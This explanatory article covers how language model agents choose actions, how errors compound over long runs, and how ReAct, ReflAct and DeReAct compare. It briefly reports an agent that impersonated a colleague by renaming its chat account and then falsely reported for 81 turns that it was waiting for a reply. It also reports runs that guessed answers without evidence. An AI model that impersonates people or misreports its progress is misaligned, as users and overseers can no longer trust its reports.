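# Freedom of action in language model agents: better task performance and more ways to fail

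## What it means to let a language model choose its next step

A language model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses what the program does next. The model may search the web, run code, edit a file, ask the user a question, or stop and give an answer. Several designs recur in research. In ReAct (2022), the model alternates written thoughts with actions and reads each result before the next step. In Reflexion, the model writes a diagnosis of a failed attempt and uses it when trying again. A planner writes out several steps before carrying out any of them. In each design, the model makes decisions that an ordinary program would settle in advance. This freedom can improve performance because the model can respond to what it finds along the way, but it also adds places where an attempt can go wrong. Whether the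 benefit outweighs the added risk depends a good deal on how well the model judges its own progress.

On its own, a language model turns text into more text. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary code around the model. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools that describes each tool and its arguments. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back for the next reply. In a survey of such programs, Lin, Sheng and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks about the latest trip of IShowSpeed, an online streamer. The model calls a web search tool with the query "IShowSpeed latest trip", the tool returns a note about a tour of China and Mongolia, and the model writes its next message with that note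 in the conversation. The cycle repeats until the model decides it has finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of steps. In the loop that *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes, each new request includes the whole history, so a mistake stays in the text the model receives at later steps.

A program can also use the same model and tools without leaving any of these choices to the model. A programmer who knows that every question needs exactly one search can write a program that searches, gives the model the page, and prints its reply. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024, distinguishes the two arrangements by what controls the order of steps. It defines workflows as systems in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes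 and tool usage". Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It also warns that agents cost more and can compound their errors.

These definitions are useful partly because the word "agent" has so many others. In a blog note also titled *Building effective agents*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that most people who use the word assume everyone shares their meaning. He praised the guide for stating a definition and keeping to it. The difference between workflows and agents is still a matter of degree. In the workflow Anthropic calls routing, a model sorts each incoming request into one of a few categories, and code then runs a fixed sequence of steps for that category. Even in this workflow, the model makes one choice about what happens next.

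### The decisions a programmer can hand over

The model's first choice is often whether to search at all. Searching takes time and adds unneeded text to the conversation if the model already knows the answer, but skipping the search produces a confident wrong answer if the model only seems to know. A workflow that always searches avoids that error, but it also runs a search for every easy question.

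A model that decides to act must pick a tool and write the tool's arguments. The programmer can restrict some of this freedom without losing much. When Anthropic built an agent for repairing software, the model used relative file paths, which depend on the folder the agent is working in, and kept getting them wrong after the agent had moved to another folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only full paths. The mistakes stopped, and the model could still choose which file to open.

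The model may also decide whether to plan at the start, only after something goes wrong, or before every step. A plan can keep a long task on course, but it is based on what the model knew at the time, and later results may contradict it.

Deciding when to reconsider is harder, because the right response depends on what has gone wrong. If a tool denies the agent permission, rewording the call won't help, and *Same Error, Different Recovery* treats stopping and telling the user as the correct action. If a file is missing, the agent may need to try another path, use another command, or tell the user that the file does not exist. A model that cannot tell these situations apart will either give up on problems it could solve or keep retrying calls that cannot succeed.

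Some agents never reconsider. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company where the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

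Finally, the agent decides when to stop. It can stop before it has enough evidence, or continue after it has found the answer and then reject it. Harnesses usually limit this decision by capping the number of steps, as companies commonly do in the agents they deploy.

### Counting the ways a run can go

The set of things a model may do at a step is its action space. Researchers draw the edge of it differently. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, count a written thought as an action, one that changes nothing outside the conversation. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agents that reason, reserve "action" for tool calls and final answers and treat the thought as a separate stage:

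P(thought, action | history) = P(thought | history) × P(action | history, thought)

The bar means "given". The model first produces a thought from everything so far, then an action from everything so far plus that thought. Both conventions describe the same behaviour, but the wider one makes errors easier to trace because a false thought changes which action comes next, even though it doesn't alter a file or open a page itself.

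A run is one attempt at a task, recorded as a sequence of thoughts, actions and results; research papers usually call it a trajectory. How many different runs are possible? Take three actions, which are to search for a page, to look up a phrase in the page, and to finish with an answer, and allow seven steps (Yao and colleagues used these actions and this limit for one set of questions about Wikipedia). To finish at step *k*, the model must have chosen search or lookup at each of the *k* − 1 steps before it, which gives 2^(*k*−1) possible sequences. Adding these up for *k* from 1 to 7 gives

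1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127

sequences that finish. Another 2⁷ = 128 use all seven steps on searches and lookups and never finish. A fixed pipeline that searches, reads and answers has one sequence.

The count leaves out the wording of queries, which accounts for most of the variety. If the model had only ten plausible phrasings for each search and ten for each lookup, the 127 finishing sequences would become more than 67 million. But many sequences make no sense, including the 63 of the 127 that begin with a lookup, before any page is open. A harness that blocked lookups until a search had succeeded would remove all 63 without ruling out any sensible run.

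The error space is the set of different ways a run can go wrong, given the decisions left to the model. The fixed pipeline can retrieve a useless page or misread a good one. The agent has a larger error space because it can make both of these mistakes and can also skip a search it needed, repeat a query that has already failed, stop too soon, or run out of steps. Its error rate, meaning how often runs go wrong, may still be lower, because it can also recover in ways the pipeline can't, such as by searching again after a useless first search. The error rate depends on how often the model takes each path, which a count of the possible paths doesn't include.

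*ReflAct* (2025) compared agents on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, a text game set in a household. Agents that acted without writing any thoughts had the most failures that no other design shared. ReAct agents, which did write thoughts, failed on some tasks that the agents without thoughts had solved. Writing thoughts therefore had mixed effects, and a designer who looked only at the failures it introduced would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether to allow it.

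### What a second try is worth

Suppose each search independently finds the right page with probability 0.6, and the answer is right whenever the page is. A pipeline that searches once is right 60% of the time. An agent can check each result and search again, up to three searches in all. If it always recognises whether a result is good, it fails only when all three searches fail, so it is right 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the time. That gain can vanish if the agent cannot tell good results from bad ones.

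Now let the agent accept a bad result 20% of the time. On each try it accepts a good result with probability 0.6, accepts a bad one with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, and searches again with the remaining probability of 0.32. Its chance of ending with the right page is

0.6 × (1 + 0.32 + 0.32²) ≈ 0.85.

If it also rejects good results half the time, the chance of accepting a good result on each try drops to 0.3 and the chance of searching again rises to 0.62. The sum becomes 0.3 × (1 + 0.62 + 0.62²) ≈ 0.60, about the same as the pipeline's starting value.

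| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no judgement | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Up to three, perfect judgement | 0.936 | 0 | 0.064 | 1.56 |
| Up to three, accepts 20% of bad results | 0.853 | 0.114 | 0.033 | 1.42 |
| Up to three, also rejects 50% of good results | 0.601 | 0.160 | 0.238 | 2.00 |

The last agent does twice as much searching as the pipeline and gets the same number of answers right. However, it gives a wrong answer 16% of the time, compared with 40% for the pipeline, and gives no answer in the remaining cases. For a medical question, that might be worth the extra searches. If the harness requires the agent to return its third result even when it would otherwise reject it, its success rate rises to about 72% and its wrong answers rise to 28%.

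More tries would not remove the wrong answers. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that when an agent retries until it accepts a result, the chance that this result is wrong equals the chance that a single try yields an accepted wrong result, divided by the chance that it yields any accepted result. For the agent that accepts 20% of bad results, this is 0.08 / 0.68, or about 12%, no matter how many times it can retry. In a task that needs ten such results in a row, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 71%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for repeated attempts in general. When the checker rarely passes bad work, a few attempts do almost as well as they would with perfect checking, but the checker's mistakes limit what a large number of attempts can achieve.

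*Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) provides a comparison for the 20% false acceptance rate. It tested two small models on 72 tasks, using public checks to decide whether to keep an answer or try again, and stricter final tests to grade the answers afterwards. For one model, 25 of the 69 accepted answers were wrong, and for the other, 11 of 62. The checks rejected no correct answers. In the terms of the calculation above, they passed about 39% of the first model's wrong answers and 16% of the second's. A model that judges its own search results has no such automatic checks and might do better or worse.

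The calculation also assumes that each search has a 60% chance of success regardless of how earlier searches went, which is optimistic. If 60% of questions were easy and always worked, while the other 40% never did, three tries with perfect judgement would still succeed only 60% of the time. Real tasks fall somewhere between these two cases. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined repeated attempts at programming problems with models of that period, including Llama 3.1 70B, and penalised code that passed its tests but contained bugs. The first few attempts solved the easy problems. On the harder problems that remained, code that passed was more likely to be wrong, so further attempts soon did more harm than good.

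### Errors over long runs

People are interested in agents mainly for tasks of dozens or hundreds of steps, where small error rates add up. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, then a run of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*t*. With 95% reliability per step, a 20-step run succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how many steps a task can have before the chance of success drops to a given level *s*, which is ln *s* / ln *p*. The chance of success falls below one half at 14 steps with 95% reliability per step and at 69 steps with 99%, so a gain of four percentage points per step allows tasks about five times as long.

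The best argument for letting a model reconsider is that repairing errors has the same effect as making each step more reliable. If 5% of steps go wrong and the agent notices and fixes 80% of those errors, only 1% of steps leave lasting damage, and a 20-step task succeeds 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. A workflow with no branch for repair succeeds only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% of the time.

The 80% figure was an assumption, but measured recovery rates so far are lower. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working in desktop applications and on websites. The agents recovered without outside help from 54.8% of errors in the desktop set, which also included some browser tasks, and from 32.8% in the web set. With those rates, the formula gives about 63% and 50% success over 20 steps. Newer models may do better. In the desktop set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered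 from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%, and both now have successors. Fixing only some of the errors in a run hardly helped. Agents completed 60.0% of runs in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none.

Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on the feedback it gets from its environment. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs. Agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake, and in 38.5% they never noticed their first mistake. In software engineering, agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, but they still solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed it. In computer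 use (here, tasks in a terminal), agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, so noticing is evidently not enough when nothing confirms that a fix has worked.

The formula's other weak point is its assumption that steps are independent. It treats the twentieth step as no harder than the first and assumes every step starts from a clean state. In practice, a wrong step leaves behind a wrong file or a wrong belief, and the next step builds on it. Rahman and colleagues found that the error rate rose from 3.0% after a correct step to 40.4% after a wrong one in software engineering, and from 5.3% to 58.1% in computer use.

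An agent with the software-engineering figures would err on about 4.8% of its steps in the long run. If those errors were independent, about 37% of 20-step runs would have none, but with this clustering the share rises to about 53%. The remaining runs have more errors on average than the simple formula suggests, which makes catching the first error more valuable. The figures do not show what causes the clustering, since hard tasks produce errors at many steps whether or not one error leads to the next.

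Sinha and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates one possible cause, past errors in the text the model reads. Their task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers scored a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Nearly all the models handled the first step almost perfectly, but their accuracy on each turn declined as the run went on.

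The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start because of the text's length. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. The researchers call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way tends to continue a record of mistakes with more mistakes.

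Versions of the Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer were an exception and stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. But reasoning may not prevent the problem everywhere. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with wrong draft solutions and told them to check the drafts first. On a set of difficult competition problems from 2025, one wrong draft cut the accuracy of the small model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 19%, and that of GPT-5, then a leading model, from 87.5% to about 82%. These drafts may have given the models more to copy than the histories of Sinha and colleagues did, because they contained whole lines of argument rather than just numbers.

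Neither experiment closely resembles an agent at work. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) came closer by pausing ALFWorld runs partway and inserting failed actions, with their error messages, into the history. The state of the game and the number of remaining moves stayed the same. Three inserted failures lowered success by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points. Neutral text of equal length accounted for most of that drop, and across all the comparisons failures lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. Reading about its own failures does seem to harm an agent's performance, but the effect is small compared with the jump that Rahman and colleagues observed after a wrong step. Most of that jump probably comes from difficult tasks and from errors damaging the state of the work.

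Deleting one failure from the history raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points. Deleting two, in a different set of runs, raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. Deletion also shortens the text, which will account for some of the gain. A harness could delete failures automatically, but an error message may be the only clue to a missing step, and an agent that loses the message may make the same mistake again.

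## ReAct: the model chooses when to think, search and answer

By 2022, researchers knew that language models often answer hard questions better when they write out their reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. But this reasoning draws only on what the model learned in training, so an early factual error can carry through to the answer. Other researchers had models choose actions in games or on websites, mostly without written reasoning. Yao and colleagues combined written reasoning with actions in ReAct, whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting".

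Their definition starts from A, the action space of the task itself, with actions such as searching for a page or opening a drawer. ReAct enlarges it to

A ∪ L

where L is the set of all possible text and ∪ means that the model may pick from either set. An action from L is a thought. It brings back no result, so the new context (everything in the run so far) is the old one with the thought at the end:

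*c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought)

L has no limit, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes good choices hard to learn. They write that the approach "requires strong language priors", which means the model must have learned a great deal from text before it meets the task. Shunyu Yao's essay *The Second Half* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a game. A player picks one of two boxes, one holding a million dollars and the other nothing, so the expected prize is half a million. Adding *n* empty boxes lowers the expected prize to 1,000,000 / (*n* + 2), which approaches zero as *n* grows. Thoughts resemble the empty boxes because they bring no direct reward.

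Yao's answer is that a language model has learned from so much text that it can produce thoughts that help with the next action, even in a game that is new to it, instead of choosing thoughts at random. Yao offers this as an intuition and admits to not fully making sense of it. If it is right, the extra freedom should help models with a lot of relevant training and hurt those with little.

The original form of ReAct involves no additional training. Yao and colleagues used Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model and began each prompt with a few solved problems, in which a person had written down thoughts, actions and results. The model then continued the same pattern on a new problem.

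### One question, five actions

The first test was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. A search returns the first five sentences of the page whose title exactly matches the model's query, or five similar titles if no such page exists. A lookup returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, like the "find" command in a browser. Yao and colleagues made the search weak so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

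One of ReAct's solved problems is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. The first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area and then find its elevation. The first search returns a description of the orogeny as an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado, but doesn't mention an eastern sector. A lookup of "eastern sector" shows that it extends into the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns a page saying the name refers to two distinct regions. The next search, for "High Plains (United States)", gives an elevation of about 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the run finishes with that range as its answer.

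A programmer could not have written the later queries in advance, because the name "High Plains" first appears in the result of the lookup. The fourth action corrects a search that reached the wrong page. A pipeline that searched once and answered would have had only a definition of the orogeny. However, a person wrote this run, so it shows what the researchers wanted the model to do. The results below show how often the model did so.

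Every solved problem for question answering has a thought before each action, so the model always thinks once and then acts once. It chooses the content of its thoughts but not their timing. Yao and colleagues relaxed this pattern for games, where a run can take more than fifty moves and a thought before each one would mostly be clutter. The solved problems for games contain only a few thoughts, and the model decides when to add one. In ALFWorld, the household text game, it types "think:" and some text where the game expects a move, and the game replies "OK." The model can think twice in a row or make ten moves without thinking. ReAct is therefore two designs with different amounts of freedom, and a reader can't tell from the name alone which one a study used.

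### Results with PaLM-540B

To find out what each part contributed, Yao and colleagues deleted parts of the solved problems in the prompt. One version left out the actions and results so that the examples showed only reasoning, and another left out the thoughts so that they showed only acting. Besides HotpotQA, the team used FEVER, in which the model must say whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. They also used ALFWorld and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million products where the agent must buy an item that fits a written request. The table gives the percentage of correct answers or completed tasks.

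| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Reasoning alone, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning alone | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |

On HotpotQA, ReAct beat acting without reasoning but did slightly worse than a model that answered directly without searching. The search tool was so weak that using it hurt accuracy about as much as it helped. Searching helped more on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ in a small detail that the model is unlikely to remember.

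Combining ReAct with reasoning alone worked best on both sets of questions. For HotpotQA, the best combination ran ReAct first and, if it had no answer after seven steps, switched to reasoning alone and took the most common of several answers. For FEVER, the best one started with reasoning alone and switched to ReAct if no answer came up at least half the time. Yao and colleagues describe this as letting the model decide when to switch, but in both cases a rule written in advance decides. Their best question-answering results therefore came from an agent inside a small workflow. Longer ReAct runs would not have closed the gap, since raising the step limit did not improve ReAct's score and only 0.84% of its correct HotpotQA runs had used all seven steps.

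The gains in the games were larger. The ALFWorld figures are each method's best result from six prompts, selected using the same 134 games on which the scores are based, so they overstate how well both methods perform. ReAct averaged 57% over the six prompts, and its worst result, 48%, was still higher than the best result for acting alone. But the gap between ReAct's best and worst prompts was 23 points, almost as large as the 26-point gap between the two methods' best results. In WebShop, ReAct completed ten percentage points more of the tasks than acting alone, and human experts completed 59.6%.

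Yao and colleagues also tested an ALFWorld agent that wrote thoughts often but could only restate the current goal and the part of it still to be done. The best score fell from 71% to 53%. These agents misjudged when they had finished part of a task and had trouble working out where in a house an object was likely to be. This suggests that the useful thoughts did more than remind the agent of its goal. But the test changed both the content and the frequency of the thoughts, so it doesn't show how much the agent gains from choosing when to think and how much from choosing what to think about.

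All these scores are low by later standards, so the comparisons between methods are now more useful than the scores themselves. Even in 2022, systems trained specially for the two question sets reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER. PaLM is also no longer in service.

### Fewer invented facts, more faulty reasoning

ReAct and reasoning alone scored similarly on HotpotQA, but they failed in different ways. Yao and colleagues labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each method by hand, and reported each kind of failure as a percentage of that method's failures. Multiplying this percentage by the method's overall failure rate (72.6% for ReAct and 70.6% for reasoning alone) gives a rough estimate of how often that kind of failure occurred among all questions.

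| Kind of failure | ReAct, share of failures | Reasoning alone, share of failures | ReAct, share of all questions | Reasoning alone, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% | 0% | 40% |
| Reasoning error, including loops | 47% | 16% | 34% | 11% |
| Empty or useless search | 23% | – | 17% | – |
| Right answer in different words from the reference | 29% | 28% | 21% | 20% |

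Access to Wikipedia prevented failures caused by made-up facts on about 40% of questions. But reasoning errors rose by about 23 percentage points and failures from useless searches added about 17, which almost exactly cancelled the gain. The close match is partly luck, because with samples of 50 each estimate could be off by about ten points. Still, the two methods clearly failed in different ways, despite having nearly the same error rate.

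Among runs with correct answers, 6% of ReAct's still contained invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for reasoning alone. If a correct answer counts only when the facts and reasoning behind it are also right, ReAct scores about 25.8% and reasoning alone about 25.3%. Someone who needs to rely on the explanation as well as the answer would therefore have a slight reason to prefer ReAct, despite its lower official score.

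Yao and colleagues attribute the worse reasoning to the strict alternation of thoughts and actions, which leaves the model less room to build an argument over several sentences. If they are right, a limit on the model's freedom caused many of these errors. This explanation is untested because they did not run HotpotQA with the model choosing when to think. The longer text and the weak search tool may also have contributed. They observed that a useless search often derailed the model's reasoning, and it then struggled to find a new line of thought.

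The loops, in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action, may have another cause. Yao and colleagues suspect their method of choosing words, which always took the most likely next one. Once the context contains a thought and an action that led nowhere, the most likely continuation may be the same pair again. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues later measured, in which a record of past mistakes makes further mistakes more likely. Looping comes directly from giving the model another turn, since neither a single search nor a chain of reasoning can get stuck in this way.

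Experiments with smaller models support Yao's point about the boxes. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of four methods on HotpotQA for versions of PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters, behind direct answers, reasoning alone and acting alone. These models had trouble learning both to reason and to act from a handful of solved problems. The researchers then trained them on 3,000 runs that had ended in correct answers, using each method's own runs to train that method, and ReAct became the best of the four. With this training, the 8-billion-parameter model using ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model using ReAct beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Yao and colleagues think that training on bare answers mostly teaches a model facts, some of them false, while training on ReAct runs teaches it how to find facts.

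### Do the thoughts cause the gain?

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) disputes the claim that thinking between moves makes an agent better, which ReAct's improvement over acting alone in ALFWorld seems to support. Verma and colleagues kept the game and the method, used newer models, and rewrote the solved problems in the prompt to see which features mattered. A fuller version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added the comparison with acting alone.

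In one variation, they combined all the thoughts in a solved problem into one long thought at the start, which amounts to planning once instead of at every step. In another, a "placebo", they replaced the thoughts with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. In a third, they kept the thoughts but took both solved problems from a different kind of household task, so an agent that had to heat something might get two solved problems about cleaning. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks completed.

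| Model | No thoughts | ReAct | All thoughts first | Placebo thoughts | ReAct, problems from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

For all three GPT models, thinking once at the start worked better than thinking along the way. Claude 3 Opus did slightly better with ReAct, but it played only 60 games and the difference was four games. These results are good evidence against the idea that ReAct works because it spreads thoughts through a run, at least in this game. ALFWorld suits planning ahead because the household changes only when the agent changes it. Bhambri and colleagues note that their variation would not be possible in a world that changed by itself. They did not repeat the HotpotQA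 experiment, where the agent often cannot know its second query until it has read the first result.

They also conclude that the content of the thoughts hardly matters, but their own figures support this less well. Placebo thoughts did as well as ReAct's or better for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but they lowered GPT-3.5 Instruct's score by nearly ten points and Claude 3 Opus's by almost half. ReAct's thoughts also made GPT-4 perform much worse than it did without any, completing 16 of 60 games instead of 42.

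An example from the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. An agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. It found the pencil and went to the first shelf, then wrote that it should try another because the shelf was empty. The second shelf had a mug on it, so the agent went looking for an empty one. It eventually concluded that it couldn't put the pencil anywhere in the room. This agent thought at every step, which gave it a chance to invent a new requirement each time. An agent that wrote all its thoughts at the start completed the same task.

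The drop in the last column is the largest effect in the study. Bhambri and colleagues infer that the models were mostly imitating the solved problems and that their apparent reasoning came from the resemblance between those problems and the new one. The models clearly depended on close examples, including when agents wrote all their thoughts first. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score with that design fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both solved problems came from another task. The researchers do not report how agents without thoughts performed in the same situation. The result is therefore a warning about prompting models of that period with examples, and it provides little evidence about whether thoughts help when the examples fit.

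Scores from different studies of ReAct are also hard to compare because the harness strongly affects them. In tests by Bhambri and colleagues, GPT-4o completed no ALFWorld tasks with any of the prompts, because it put explanations before its moves and the game accepted only bare moves. The researchers chose not to strip out the explanations with code, so that every model faced the same conditions. In *ReflAct*, the same model completed 85.1% of ALFWorld tasks with ReAct and 76.1% without thoughts. The WebShop results from Bhambri and colleagues also provide almost no evidence about which design is better. No design scored above 9% with any model, compared with 40% in the original ReAct paper, and the leading models faced only 50 requests each, so one purchase changed a score by two percentage points.

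### Thoughts that lead the agent astray

*ReflAct* helps to reconcile these findings by measuring how a thought changes the agent's next move. The test used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model whose probabilities for each possible action could be read directly. In one game, the agent had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. Without a thought, the model gave heating the highest probability but still gave some to other moves. A relevant thought made the model more certain of a suitable move, while a false one made a wrong move more likely. Once it had a thought, the model relied much less on the rest of the history.

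They then measured the entropy of the model's choices, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many actions and zero when it puts all of it on one. Across 134 ALFWorld tasks, average entropy fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with ReAct. If these figures use natural logarithms, that is like going from three or four equally likely actions to little more than one. Thoughts narrowed the model's choices whether or not the thoughts were true, which would explain why they can raise one model's score and sharply lower another's.

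In one run, for example, a ReAct agent looking for a bar of soap took a soap bottle from a cabinet and put it back. In its next thought, it planned to look for the bar in the same cabinet, although it had just seen the contents, and it repeated this loop until the run failed. The thought covered only the next move and left out what the agent already knew.

GPT-4o completed 102 of the 134 tasks without thoughts and 114 with ReAct. The tasks that only ReAct solved therefore outnumber the tasks that only the other agent solved by 12. ReAct may have failed some of the latter by chance, since two runs of the same agent can also end differently.

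The remedy in *ReflAct* is to change what the model thinks about while leaving the action space unchanged. A ReAct agent thinks about its next action, but *ReflAct* instructs the model to "reflect on the agent's state in relation to the task goal" before it acts. For example, instead of writing that it has found a spray bottle and must now take it, the agent writes that it is at cabinet 2, has found the bottle, and is closer to putting it on the toilet. *ReflAct* also rewrites the solved problem in the prompt to match.

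| Model | No thoughts | Plan at the start only | ReAct | ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.3 | 59.0 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 30.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |

On ALFWorld, a single plan at the start did as well as ReAct or better with every model, which is consistent with Verma and colleagues' results. Contrary to their results, the wording of the thoughts mattered a great deal, and changing it doubled the smallest model's score. Having that model state its situation, its goal or both gave lower scores than ReAct, so the useful part seems to be comparing the situation with the goal. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, the two models whose failures were compared task by task, ReflAct never failed a task that both other agents had solved. Even after further attempts, each with a written diagnosis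 of the last failure, the ReAct agents did not reach ReflAct's first-attempt score.

A ReflAct agent can still write anything, so in principle it can make every mistake a ReAct agent can. It makes fewer because the instruction directs its thoughts to facts it can check against the history. However, all of these tests used text games, and none covered mathematics or programming.

### A second model that can refuse an answer

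In ReAct, the model that does the work also decides when the work is finished. *DeReAct* (Vohra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes that decision away from it by dividing the system into three parts. One model thinks and proposes actions as in ReAct. A second, the critic, can block an action before the harness runs it, for instance because it breaks a condition of the task. A third, the context manager, rewrites a short summary after every action, keeping only facts that the tool results support and none of the first model's unverified reasoning. The context manager accepts a final answer only if the summary supports it.

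They tested the system on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require search and other tools, and on 489 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the average success rate on a single attempt, in percent.

| Model that chooses the actions | GAIA, ReAct | GAIA, DeReAct | Bugs, ReAct | Bugs, DeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 34.9 | 41.4 | 37.0 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 48.9 | 54.1 |
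| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 65.6 |

The checks raised the scores of the two weaker models by four to seven points, although the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on GAIA could be due to chance. They made no clear difference to the strongest model. For Qwen3, the context manager accounted for most of the gain on GAIA, and the critic for most of the gain in bug fixing. With the context manager alone, Qwen3 fixed fewer bugs than with plain ReAct. A designer therefore needs to know which decisions a model handles badly before taking them away from the model.

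The checks helped Claude Opus 4.5 more than its success rates show. Vohra and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, to review the GAIA runs without showing it which answers were right. By its count, 21.0% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs with ReAct included an admission of guessing, compared with 15.1% with the checks. The share of runs with complete evidence for the answer rose from 61.3% to 69.7%. A correct guess scores the same as a researched answer, so most of this improvement does not show in the score. It would still matter to someone relying on the answers, as would the invented facts behind some correct HotpotQA answers.

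A poor checker lowered success on GAIA. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 served as context manager for Claude Opus 4.5, with the longer of two settings for how much history the agent kept, it rejected 95.9% of the proposed answers and success fell to 56.6%. When Claude Opus 4.5 itself filled that role, it rejected 55.7% and success was 62.6%. The same loss appeared in the earlier calculation, where an agent that often rejected good search results lost all its gains from extra tries.

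Rejected answers also cost money, because the agent has to keep working. On GAIA, the checks raised the average cost of a run with Claude Opus 4.5 from $1.70 to $4.85, at list prices. For Qwen3, the average rose from 2 cents to $3.67. A typical Qwen3 run with the checks cost only 35 cents, but at least one in twenty reached the limit of 1,000 steps without producing an answer that the context manager accepted.

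## Search agents: when to look something up and when to stop

A company may want a language model to answer questions about documents that the model never saw in training. The simplest solution, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), is a program that finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt with the question. The program usually converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. It converts the question the same way, fetches the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, and asks the model for an answer. This fixed form of RAG always searches exactly once per question.

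One search is unnecessary if the model already knows the answer, and often too little for a hard question. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, point out that the result depends on the user's original wording, and that the program cannot correct a search that brings back the wrong passages. In the agent form, which they call agentic RAG, searching is one of several actions, and the model picks one at each step:

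action ∈ {search, reason, use another tool, STOP}

As in ReAct, the model also writes each query, so a later query can use what an earlier one found.

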